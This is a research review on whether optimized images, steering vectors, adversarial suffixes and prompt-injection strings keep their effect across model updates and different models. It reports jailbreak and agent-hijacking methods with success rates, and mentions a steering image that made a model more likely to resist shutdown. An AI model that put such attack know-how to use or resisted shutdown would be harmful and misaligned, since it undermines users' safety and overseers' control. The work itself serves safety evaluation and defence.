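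But the images tuned to *raise* the scores undermine this argument. On the four open models, the image tuned to lower the shutdown score lowered it by 2.9 points on average, and the image tuned to raise it also lowered it, by 2.4 points. The direction of tuning made almost no difference, so it seems that optimized images generally lower this score compared with a random image. The refusal results support the argument better, because the image tuned to lower the score lowered it by 2.7 points on average, while the one tuned to raise it lowered it by 0.3. Steering could explain that difference of about 2.4 points.

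Only the two GPT-4 variants moved as intended in both directions, and their gains in refusal were only around 2 points, or about three questions. GPT-4-Turbo's refusal rate, measured by counting answers rather than from probabilities, fell by 0.7 points, or one question.

The small test sets matter most for sycophancy. A rate near 50% measured on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points, twice the 7-point drop on GPT-4-Turbo. Comparing the same questions with and without the image narrows that margin somewhat, but the paper's tables also report different results. With the joint image, GPT-4-Turbo's sycophancy is 39% in one table and 41% in another. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same two tables give 54%, which is no change, and 51%. The 7.6-point drop in GPT-4-Turbo's shutdown score is more credible because it rests on 300 questions, but it is undesirable in a safeguard because it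 makes the model more likely to resist shutdown.

Joint images transferred better than single-model ones, which is a better reason for optimism. On the four open models, the joint image lowered refusal by an average of 2.7 points. The image tuned only on Idefics2 lowered it by 0.8 points, and the one tuned only on LLaVA-1.5 raised it by 0.3. Images tuned on ten models might do much better, but the improvement from one model to two is weak evidence for that.

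### Updates of the source models

The comparison between LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT may be the most relevant for a team with a working image, because it resembles an ordinary version upgrade. The image tuned only on LLaVA-1.5 lowered that model's refusal score by 22.6 points. It had almost no effect on LLaVA-NeXT, which scored 88.0 with this image and 87.9 with a random one. The corresponding sycophancy image lowered the sycophancy score by 29.8 points on LLaVA-1.5 but raised it by 0.7 on LLaVA-NeXT.

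Phute and Balakrishnan did not test steering images on quantized, fine-tuned or further-trained copies of LLaVA-1.5 or Idefics2, or on copies retrained from another seed. The images would be most likely to keep working on quantized and lightly fine-tuned copies. The poor results on the seven unseen models are therefore weak evidence of whether an image would still work after a milder change, such as brief fine-tuning.

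The closed models are also old, with GPT-4V and GPT-4-Turbo dating from 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 2024. Newer models may process images quite differently, and it is hard to guess whether that would help or hurt.

### Other optimized images used as safeguards

Several other groups have built safeguards from optimized images, usually choosing the images for their effect on the model's answers. *UniGuard* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tuned a layer of noise for the operator to add to every incoming image and a string to append to the text. It tuned both on LLaVA-1.5 to make 574 harmful strings less likely as output. The paper then tested the model against adversarial images and toxic text, and counted an attack as successful if a classifier rated the answer as abusive in any of several ways.

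The safeguard cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5, the source model, from 81.6% to 25.2%. It had less effect on two other open vision-language models. The rate fell from 37.2% to 25.0% on MiniGPT-4, a drop 22% as large as on LLaVA-1.5, and from 59.8% to 59.4% on InstructBLIP, a drop less than 1% as large. When Oh and colleagues kept the image noise but replaced the tuned string with the plain sentence "DO NOT include harmful content in your response", the rate on InstructBLIP fell to 43.8%. The plain sentence therefore transferred to InstructBLIP better than the tuned string, although the two had done about equally well on LLaVA-1.5.

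The noise contributed less than a reader might infer from the headline figure. On LLaVA-1.5, the stronger version of the noise, used without any text, left an attack success rate of 38.8%, while blurring the image left 39.0%. Blurring needs no tuning, but it isn't a reliable substitute, because it raised the rate to 69.3% on InstructBLIP.

*DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the idea behind VISOR. The method shrinks the user's picture and surrounds it with a trainable border, which leaves the picture's content intact. The researchers compute a harmfulness direction from the difference in activations between 470 malicious and 470 harmless requests. They then train the border to push malicious requests past a threshold along that direction while keeping harmless ones below another threshold. A VISOR image pushes every request the same way. DAVSP's design is probably better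 for a safeguard, because a model that refuses everything is of no use.

Zhang and colleagues report that the border also works on other models without further tuning. However, they deploy it together with a written safety prompt, and a transfer result for the pair doesn't isolate the border's contribution. The InstructBLIP results suggest that the prompt could account for much of the effect.

*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) describes a related safeguard, a learned visual or textual input that makes a vision-language model apply its text-based safety training to harmful images. Such a safeguard can only activate safety behaviour that the language model has already learned, so it would presumably lose the behaviour it depends on if a developer swapped in a language model with different safety training.

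### Steering vectors on updated models

Anyone who can run a model on their own hardware can skip the image and add the vector directly to the activations. Transfer then no longer depends on how the model maps pixels to activations, only on whether the old direction still represents the same thing in the new model, which it often does when the two models are closely related.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between versions of the same model. They divided the gain from transferred vectors by the gain from vectors trained on the receiving model itself, whereas retained effect divides by the gain on the source model. Vectors from a base model (the version before training as an assistant) gave the assistant version 94% of the gain from its own vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74% for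 Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The reverse direction worked less well, giving 28% to 38% of the possible gain. Transfer involving specialised versions was sometimes worse still. Vectors from the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B gave its mathematics version 5% of the possible gain, and vectors from the mathematics version made the assistant version worse at mathematics (−34%). All these models have the same size and layout, so matching on both does not guarantee that vectors will transfer well.

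Part of what carries over may be quite shallow. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mostly made the model more likely to start its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt without the vector produced about three quarters of the vector's improvement.

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found stronger transfer. Their vector discourages a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from repeatedly rechecking its work. It raised the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 60.8% to 78.4%. The same vector, unchanged, added 15.4 points on Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and 8.6 on DeepScaleR-1.5B, or 88% and 49% of the original gain. Both of these models were made by training the DeepSeek model further with reinforcement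 learning, so the comparison tests whether the vector survives a model update.

The task was favourable, though, because Zhuang and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens and the vector shortened the source model's answers by about a third. Some of the gain probably came from answers that now finished within the limit, and any model that tends to write overly long answers would benefit in the same way.

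A steering vector must be converted before it is used in an independently trained model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that vectors moved directly between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, had the opposite of their intended effect. If the copies differed by a random rotation, the vectors would have almost no effect, so it is unclear whether the reversal would also occur in large models. The proposed fix is to estimate the rotation from one batch of activations and apply it to the vector before use. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) applies a similar idea to models of different sizes within a family, using a learned linear map to transfer vectors from a small model to a larger one.

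A translated vector doesn't help API customers, who would still need a new image. There is also little evidence on the behaviours that matter most for safety. The figures from Sinii and Zhuang concern mathematics. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) moved vectors between separately fine-tuned copies of one model, but covered only sentiment. A refusal vector might transfer less well, because developers often retrain refusal on purpose when they update a model.

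## Adversarial images across training checkpoints and across vision-language models

In July 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tested an adversarial image on later checkpoints of the model it was optimized on, as part of a study of more than 40 open vision-language models. The image lost most of its effect once the model had been trained for two more passes through the data.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

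Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of vision-language models that share training code but differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 of their own, built on newer language models such as Llama 3 and Gemma. This variety let them test whether an image transferred better between models that shared a particular component.

The researchers tuned each image for 50,000 steps and tested it on harmful requests they had left out of the tuning. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to someone with bad intentions). They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%, so a score of 40% means an average rating of 2.6, not that 40% of the attacks succeeded.

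The first experiment used images tuned on 30 models, one model at a time. Every image worked on its source model after fewer than 500 tuning steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. None of the images transferred to another model, even one that shared the source model's vision encoder or language model.

They then formed three groups of eight models and tuned one image on each group. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on no models outside it. Surprisingly, tuning an image on eight models took about as many steps as tuning it on one.

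Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about $10^{104}$ forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. One image could perhaps hold a separate trick for each of eight models, none of which would have to work on a ninth. But freedom can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial images for ordinary classifiers also have far more possible forms than a suffix, and about half of the ordinary ones in Nakkiran's experiments fooled a freshly trained network.

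In contrast, Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that images tuned on three versions of MiniGPT-4 did transfer to four other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues think Niu's scoring method explains much of the difference. Niu's group counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often the models complied without the image. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer's team saw across its own models with no attack. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA one of the requests featured in Niu's paper without any image, it produced nearly the same harmful answer.

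### Later checkpoints of the same model

The experiments closest to a model update used nine variants of one model that differed only in their training. All nine joined the same CLIP encoder to the same seven-billion-parameter Vicuna language model, through a connector that started from the same random weights.

Schaeffer and colleagues tuned an image on the variant trained for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data. They then tried the unchanged image on versions trained for 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs. It worked best on the first two, less well at 2 epochs and worst at 3. By then the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% for no attack and about 87.5% on the source model:

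$$R = \frac{40-30}{87.5-30} \approx 17\%$$

The published scores are approximate, so the retained effect could be from about 10% to 25%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared, although nobody had tried to make the model safer. The model saw no new examples or tasks, which suggests that ordinary drift in the weights was enough to cause the loss. But going from one epoch to three triples the training, so this was not a small update.

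Another experiment added data instead of repeating it. Three variants trained on the same data as the source model plus one or two further collections of image questions and answers. Their scores rose from about 15% without the image to between 40% and 60% with it:

$$R_{\text{low}} = \frac{40-15}{87.5-15} \approx 34\% \qquad R_{\text{high}} = \frac{60-15}{87.5-15} \approx 62\%$$

Each of these three variants was trained from the common starting weights, not from the finished source model. A little surprisingly, the image did better on the variants with new data than on the source's three-epoch descendant, which had none. Perhaps the amount of training matters more than whether the data is new, but four target models are too few to settle that.

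One change in the training procedure stopped transfer. Developers often train a vision-language model in two stages, first the connector alone, with the language model frozen, and then both together. The source model had skipped the first stage, and earlier work had found that skipping it made no difference to performance. The adversarial image tuned on this model had no effect on the two-stage variant.

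The first stage in effect starts the joint training from a different connector. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer, which fits the emphasis on connectors in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Retraining the connector from scratch might therefore stop old adversarial images from working, even with the same encoder and language model, though this prediction rests on a single pair of models.

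Tuning on several models did help when they were close relatives of the target. For each of the nine variants, Schaeffer and colleagues tuned an image on the other eight and tested it on the one left out. Each image reached nearly the maximum score on its target, except when the target was the two-stage model, where the image again had no effect. Tuning on two relatives gave results between those for one and eight.

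For many of these targets, the source models included both earlier and later versions. For example, the image for the two-epoch target was tuned on checkpoints from 1 to 3 epochs. A team preparing for an update has only earlier checkpoints. The three-epoch target is the fairest test of that situation because the set had no later checkpoint, and the image worked there too. This suggests that the 17% figure comes more from tuning on a single checkpoint than from a fixed rate of decay.

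### Images on fine-tuned copies

Many companies fine-tune an open vision-language model rather than train their own. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well adversarial images survive this fine-tuning. They tuned ordinary images on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B, under four limits on how much each pixel could change. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,927 examples of careful reasoning about unsafe requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer used the phrase "Sure, here is" and contained no refusal.

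The adversarial images succeeded 85% to 99% of the time on the original model, which refused over 99% of the same requests without an attack. When fine-tuning changed only the language model, the images still succeeded 41% to 71% of the time, keeping 44% to 73% of their original effect. Fine-tuning the connector as well made little further difference. But when fine-tuning also changed the vision encoder, the success rate fell to 0% for all four kinds of image. A smaller model with two billion weights showed the same pattern.

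The safety training alone cannot explain the zeros, because the language model had the same training in the versions where images still worked. The narrow definition of success does not seem to explain them either. In a separate test, the fully fine-tuned model was given 1,225 provocative pieces of text to continue. It wrote something toxic for 15% of them without an image and for 8% to 11% with the ordinary adversarial images.

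The vision encoder may therefore matter most to whether an adversarial image keeps working. Schaeffer's nine variants do not test this, because their training changed only the connector and the language model. In Wang's experiment, fine-tuning on fewer than 4,000 examples was enough to disable the images, so even a short run can have a large effect.

Fine-tuning for general helpfulness can make a model refuse less even without an attack, which makes an adversarial image's retained effect harder to measure. Wang and colleagues trained the language model on 205,000 ordinary image questions, and its rate of non-refusal on harmful requests rose from 0.4% to 45% with no attack. For the images with the smallest pixel changes, the success rate under the "Sure, here is" rule fell from 85% to 4%, a retained effect of about 4%. Yet the model failed to refuse 91% of requests with the same images. Subtracting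 the no-attack baselines from the non-refusal rates gives a retained effect of 47%.

Harmful answers that are worded differently count as failures in the low figure, and irrelevant answers count as successes in the high figure. The true figure is probably in between. The difference matters little to someone deploying the model, since the fine-tuning had already removed much of its safety training.

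Newer attacks work better on models they weren't tuned on. Wang and colleagues report that images designed to survive fine-tuning succeeded 86.5% of the time on the fully fine-tuned 7B model, though they still transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one image tuned on Qwen2-VL-7B, with some added text, succeeded on average 52% of the time on five other open models, compared with 6% for no attack.

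### Images that only cause wrong descriptions

Some adversarial images only have to make a model misreport what it is shown, for instance by describing a photograph of a dog as a harbour. These transfer much more readily, including to commercial models, than jailbreak images, which have to get past a model's refusal. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

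Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tested the 2025 method and a stronger one on newer models. They tuned the images on a few open vision encoders, not on the commercial models. The table gives the share of images for which the model described the attacker's chosen picture instead of the real one. A dash means they reported no result for that model.

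| Model | 2025 method, 100 images | Newer method, 100 images | 2025 method, 1,000 images | Newer method, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low reasoning effort) | 98% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
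| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

The 2025 method's success rate fell by more than half between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. But later models are not always harder to fool. The newer method succeeded 67% of the time on Claude 3.7 and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Some of these changes could come from the scoring, because GPT-4o judged the older models' answers and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the newer models' answers. The bar for success was also rather low, since an answer counted if the judge gave it a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's answers to the newer images matched all the keywords that people had chosen for the attacker's picture. The results for 1,000 images are probably better estimates than those for 100, and they are mostly lower.

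A second group found somewhat lower rates for the 2025 method. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 86% on GPT-4o, 63% on GPT-5-mini, 77% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 3 Flash. Even the lowest rate is far above what Schaeffer's jailbreak images achieved on unfamiliar open models.

The 2025 method tunes each misleading picture separately, but this tailoring isn't essential. Sun and colleagues also trained a program that produces noise for a chosen description without seeing the picture the noise will cover, and this noise still succeeded between 59% and 68% of the time on five commercial models. So universality may not explain the difference between jailbreak images and misleading pictures, even though a jailbreak image has to work with many different requests and a misleading picture only has to produce one result.

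The attack's goal seems a better explanation. Models from different developers learn to recognise much the same objects, so if one encoder represents an image as a harbour, another has a good chance of doing the same. The receiving model then describes what its encoder detects, as it normally would. A jailbreak image, however, has to counteract refusal training, which differs between developers, and it has to do so through a connector it was not tuned on.

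Some of these pictures may not count as illusions, because a model's output is partly right if it mentions a faint harbour that really is drawn over a dog. Zhao and colleagues observed that the noise in successful images contains clearer shapes related to the attacker's picture. When they asked people to look for altered images, the participants spotted 42% of them.

### The models or the optimization

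Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that a different optimization might have changed their findings significantly. The evidence since then suggests that it would have.

Sun and colleagues also tested AttackVLM, a 2023 method that likewise tunes adversarial images on open encoders. It succeeded on 2% of images against GPT-4o, compared with 86% for the 2025 method. Both tests used the same commercial model, so the improvement came from how the researchers made the images.

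Jailbreak images show a similar contrast. Cui and colleagues compared their image with one made by an older method, tuning both on Qwen2-VL-7B. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the two did about equally well on that source model, at 73% and 70%. On the five other open models, the new image averaged 52% and the old one 5%, which is no better than using no attack. If Cui's team had tested only the older image, they would have repeated the 2024 finding.

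The added text accounts for part of the new result. On four of the five models, the text alone averaged 26% and the text with the image 58%. On the source model, the image raised success from 10% to 73%. The image's own retained effect is therefore about half:

$$R = \frac{58-26}{73-10} \approx 51\%$$

One of the four, a LLaVA model, complied with 91% of the requests after reading the text alone, so the image had almost nothing to add. Leaving it out raises the retained effect to about two thirds. On Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to the source model, the image raised success from 0.4% to 36%, a retained effect of 57%. (A blank image would have been a better control than no image, because some models become less cautious when they see any picture.)

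Transfer still depends heavily on the model. Even with the improved optimization, Cui's image lost a third to a half of its effect on other open models, and it had less effect on commercial ones. Average success on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20% to 32%. These are small, cheap models, and the researchers had removed the most harmful requests from the test. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests, so the gain on each was only five to seven requests.

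Schaeffer's team used the same optimization throughout the 2024 study, so it can't explain why models closely related to the source model behaved very differently from unrelated ones. But the plainness of that optimization probably explains much of the near-total failure of transfer between unrelated models. A direct test would run the newer method on the Prismatic models, which Cui and colleagues did not include.

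The 2024 results are still the best evidence on how well plainly tuned images survive model updates, because neither Wang nor Cui followed an image through successive checkpoints. A team that tunes an image on one version of its model should expect similar losses. It could probably reduce them by tuning on several checkpoints or fine-tuned copies, as long as the next version's vision encoder and connector stay close to the old ones.

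## Optimized text on separately trained models

Much of adversarial suffixes' reputation for transferring well comes from a 2023 paper in which Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones. They reported success on 87.9% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 53.6% to GPT-4, 66% to Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Later tests have mostly found less transfer. The way the 2023 paper counted successes explains part of the difference, but the choice of models probably explains more.

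### Four attempts per request

Zou and colleagues tuned two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on that pair plus two Guanaco models. They made a fourth by joining the three. The table gives success rates over 388 requests. In the headline figures, a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked.

| Attempt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
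| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Only the last row comes close to the headline figures, and even there the paper gives two figures for GPT-4, 53.6% in the text and 46.9% in the table. PaLM-2's answers varied from one try to the next, so the researchers generated eight for each suffix and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 66% success rate therefore allows up to 32 tries per request.

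Suppose attempt $i$ works on a share $p_i$ of requests, and that success with one suffix says nothing about success with another. Then

$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If the three attempts on GPT-4 with known success rates were independent, at least one would succeed on $1 - 0.655 \times 0.709 \times 0.758$, or 65%, of requests. The measured rate was 47%, even with a fourth attempt, so the suffixes tended to work on the same requests.

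An attacker can keep trying, so the last row is a fair measure of risk. A safety team that attaches one tuned string to every request gets only one attempt each time, so the single-suffix rows are a better guide for that use.

Adding the Guanaco models to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. This is encouraging for joint optimization, but it rests on one suffix, and another run of the search might have turned out differently. Transfer rose during the first half of the 500 tuning steps and then declined, while the loss on the source models kept falling. The later steps were probably fitting details of those particular models.

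Zou and colleagues also suspected that their suffixes transferred better to the GPT models because of the source models they chose. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so in a sense it was a small copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and others trained to imitate it, and the same may be true of suffixes.

### Thirteen open models

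Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of targets, 13 open models. They used the same search method and the same three combinations of source models, and tuned three suffixes for each combination. They subtracted each model's score without the suffix from its score with it, and judged answers with a safety classifier instead of a list of refusal phrases.

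Six of the 13 models were Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models, two of each. Their developers had used preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. On all six, the average gain from a suffix was close to zero. Developers had only fine-tuned the other seven on example answers, and results on those models were mixed. Suffixes from at least some of the source combinations worked on Guanaco-7B, Koala-7B and MPT-7B, but suffixes mostly failed on OpenChat-3.5.

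These results are consistent with the 2023 measurements. When Meade and colleagues copied the original set-up exactly, including its scoring, the suffixes succeeded more than 80% of the time on all four models both groups tested. The rate was higher than in the original on MPT-7B (87.6% against 65.3%) and lower on Vicuna-13B (83.2% against 95.5%). On Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the 2023 paper gave no transfer results, the same suffixes succeeded 0% of the time.

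The comparison also includes the 2023 paper's score for a source model, which makes it possible to estimate the retained effect. Zou's suffixes raised Vicuna-7B's compliance from 1.0% to 91.8%, a gain of 90.8 points. The best single suffix therefore kept about half of its effect on GPT-3.5, 29% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2:

$$R_{\text{GPT-3.5}} = \frac{47.4-1.8}{90.8} \approx 50\% \qquad R_{\text{GPT-4}} = \frac{34.5-8.0}{90.8} \approx 29\% \qquad R_{\text{Claude 2}} = \frac{1.8-0}{90.8} \approx 2\%$$

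Meade and colleagues tuned their suffixes for about 1,730 steps on average, which may have hurt transfer, as Zou's experiment suggests extra steps do. But the exact copy of the original set-up used 500 steps and still failed on Llama 2. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, did no better on the six preference-optimized models. The main experiment also tested each suffix on the same 25 requests used to tune it, which should have made success easier.

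Suffixes tuned on the six resistant models did not transfer much either. Those from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and vice versa. There were a few exceptions among closely related models. Suffixes transferred between the two Starling models added 48 points in one direction.

Some of these failures are less informative than they look, because the suffixes barely worked even on the model they were tuned on. Those tuned on Llama-2-13B added only 4 points on that model, or one request in 25. The suffixes tuned on Gemma-2B are a better test of transfer, since they added 50.7 points on that model but did almost nothing outside the Gemma family.

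### Hijacking agents in 2026

Many models now work as agents that read emails or files and act through software tools. An attacker can hide an instruction in something the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tuned strings that make an agent more likely to follow such an instruction. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the unwanted action, such as sending an email, so they didn't need to judge the wording of an answer.

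The strings were tuned on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and then tested unchanged on seven others. Some strings were tuned for a single task and others to work across many.

| Model | Tuned for one task | Tuned for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
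| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings tuned for many tasks did worse on the source model but better on the larger Qwen models and on Gemini. Here, tuning for many tasks seems to have helped transfer too, perhaps because a string that has to work in many situations can depend less on the details of any one of them.

The ratio of raw success rates suggests that these strings kept 76% of their effect on Qwen3-32B. That is probably too high, because the hidden instruction sometimes works with no tuned string around it. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in messaging-app tasks and about 20% in banking tasks. If the larger Qwen models also sometimes follow plain instructions, the tuning accounts for only part of their 22% to 36% success rates.

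The selection of test cases has the opposite effect. Hofer and colleagues used only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which makes the source rate higher than it would be on a fresh sample and makes transfer look worse by comparison. Across all 80 combinations of user task and attack, the source rate was only about 24%.

The near-zero results on GPT-5 are also partly due to how hard that model is to hijack. Even when GPT-5 wrote readable attacks and refined them against an agent running on GPT-5, they succeeded only 4.7% of the time. When GPT-5-mini wrote them, the rate was 0.4%. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 were also of a different kind from those that worked on Qwen3-4B. Text posing as an urgent order from an administrator often hijacked Qwen3-4B on the first try, but GPT-5 tended to ignore it and continue with the user's task.

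### Suffixes from twenty models

*AnchorRep* tests transfer between open models on a larger scale, using 100 suffixes from each of 20 source models. The five targets were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen-1.5-14B and Phi-3-medium. Only Mistral was clearly vulnerable. Suffixes tuned on one source model succeeded on Mistral 47% of the time, and those from 18 others averaged 34%. On the other four targets, transferred suffixes succeeded 0% to 6% of the time.

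The target seems to matter more than the source here. On the four resistant models, even suffixes tuned on the target itself succeeded only 1% to 5% of the time, so there was little effect to transfer. The Vicuna figure is hard to believe, though, because suffixes tuned on Vicuna-7B for one request at a time worked 5% of the time in this test and 99% in Zou's. *AnchorRep* used stricter scoring that discards garbled and repetitive answers, which may explain part of the gap. A second set of attacks in the same study, tuned on Vicuna with different software, succeeded at least 32% of the time. The study's low transfer rates for Vicuna are therefore weak evidence that the model resists suffixes.

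The study then trained each target to resist transfer. The method adds a small set of extra weights and trains them on 30 harmful requests without adversarial suffixes. The training pushes the model's internal representations of those requests away from another model's. Other terms in the loss train the model to refuse the requests while keeping its ordinary answers unchanged. Afterwards, transferred suffixes succeeded about 1% of the time on Mistral and between 0% and 1.1% on the other four. Llama-3's rate was already about 1% before this training, so it did not improve.

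Some of the large drop on Mistral could come from a difference in scoring. An automatic system scored the original models. For the trained models, people also checked the apparent successes and rejected answers that sounded compliant but contained nothing usable. The trained models often gave such answers, for example by describing invented products.

It is also doubtful that the change in representations stopped the attacks. One version of the Mistral training left out the part that pushes representations apart, and transferred suffixes still succeeded 0% of the time. Without that part, though, the model refused 32 percentage points more of the requests in a test of over-cautious refusals. So the other parts of the training were enough to block the suffixes, and pushing representations apart mainly helped keep the model useful.

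### Another run of the same training

A developer might also retrain a model from scratch with the same data and methods. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how this affects a large set of jailbreak prompts. They started with 75 small models of one billion weights each, from three separate training runs on each of 25 data recipes (different selections of training text). They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

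The researchers gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 answers to each. They called a prompt reliable on a model if at least 90% of the model's answers were not refusals. For any pair of models, they then computed the *carry-over rate*, which is the share of prompts reliable on one model that are also reliable on the other. They also computed the *flip share*, which is the share of all prompts that are reliable on exactly one of the two.

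Out of every 1,000 prompts, on average about 216 are reliable on each of two models that share a training run and differ only in the order of their safety examples. Of these, 162 are reliable on both models, so the carry-over rate is 162/216, or 75%. The other 54 on each model are not reliable on the other, so the flip share is 108/1,000, or 10.8%. When the two models come from separate training runs on the same data, the number of prompts reliable on both falls to 132.

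| What differs between the two models | Carry-over rate | Flip share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety examples | 75.0% | 10.8% | 0.984 |
| Training run | 60.9% | 17.0% | 0.811 |
| Training run and data recipe | 58.7% | 17.9% | 0.779 |

The last column shows how closely the two models agree on which prompts work better, corrected for sampling randomness. A new training run lowers agreement much more than also switching to new data does. This held for all 25 recipes, and the gap between the first two rows was similar in smaller models.

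The 75% in the first row is a more realistic ceiling than 100%, because many prompts have success rates near the 90% threshold and a few unlucky samples can move one across it. Complete reversals, where a prompt worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other, occurred about once in 240,000 comparisons between models from the same run and about once in 480 between models from separate runs.

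Retraining looks less disruptive when measured by average success. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and found that they worked 93% as often on a model from another run of the same recipe. An attacker with many jailbreaks would therefore lose little from a retraining. Relying on one prompt is riskier, because the best of 91 attack templates on one model was still the best on a separate run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of safety examples changed.

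Very few prompts were reliable on every model. Of the 3,212 prompts, 151 (4.7%) were reliable on all twelve models built from one data recipe. Across all 150 models, the share fell to 0.4%, or about 13 prompts. Part of that drop is due to the larger number of models on which a prompt has to be reliable.

Retraining with the same recipe and random seed did not reproduce the original model. Chang and colleagues repeated one training run twice, with identical starting weights and the data in the same order. Models from the repeated runs correlated at 0.844 with each other and with the original, barely above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Graphics processors add numbers in slightly varying order, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training. A developer who wants an old prompt to behave as before therefore has to keep the old weights.

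The 3,212 prompts came from two public collections of jailbreaks, and none was tuned on any of these models. The carry-over rate therefore compares two target models rather than a source and a target. A suffix tuned on one of the 150 models would probably lose more of its effect on another, because the search would also pick up quirks of the first model, as it did in Nakkiran's experiments with image classifiers. These figures are best read as an optimistic estimate for tuned text.

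The models were small and poorly defended. The automatic judge counted 53% of all answers as non-refusals, but a human check suggested the true figure was about 28%. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four of the models by hand, the difference between shared and separate training runs remained but was somewhat smaller.

### Base model, safety training or size

How the target was trained for safety seems to be the best predictor of whether a tuned suffix works on it at all. Meade and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison by testing several models built on the same seven-billion-weight Llama 2 base. Suffixes tuned for 100 steps directly on each model gained at least 40 points on the versions that had only been fine-tuned, but nothing on the official chat version, which had gone through preference optimization and extensive testing by people trying to break it.

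One of those vulnerable versions was trained on the official chat model's answers. It refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of them across five tests, but it did not acquire the original's resistance to suffixes. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore a poor guide to whether tuned text will work on a model.

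But preference optimization may not be the cause. Meade and colleagues also trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-weight model on the same data, one with preference optimization and one with plain fine-tuning, and suffixes broke both about as easily. They suggest that the model's small size or the limited data may have weakened the training. The amount and variety of safety training could matter more than the method.

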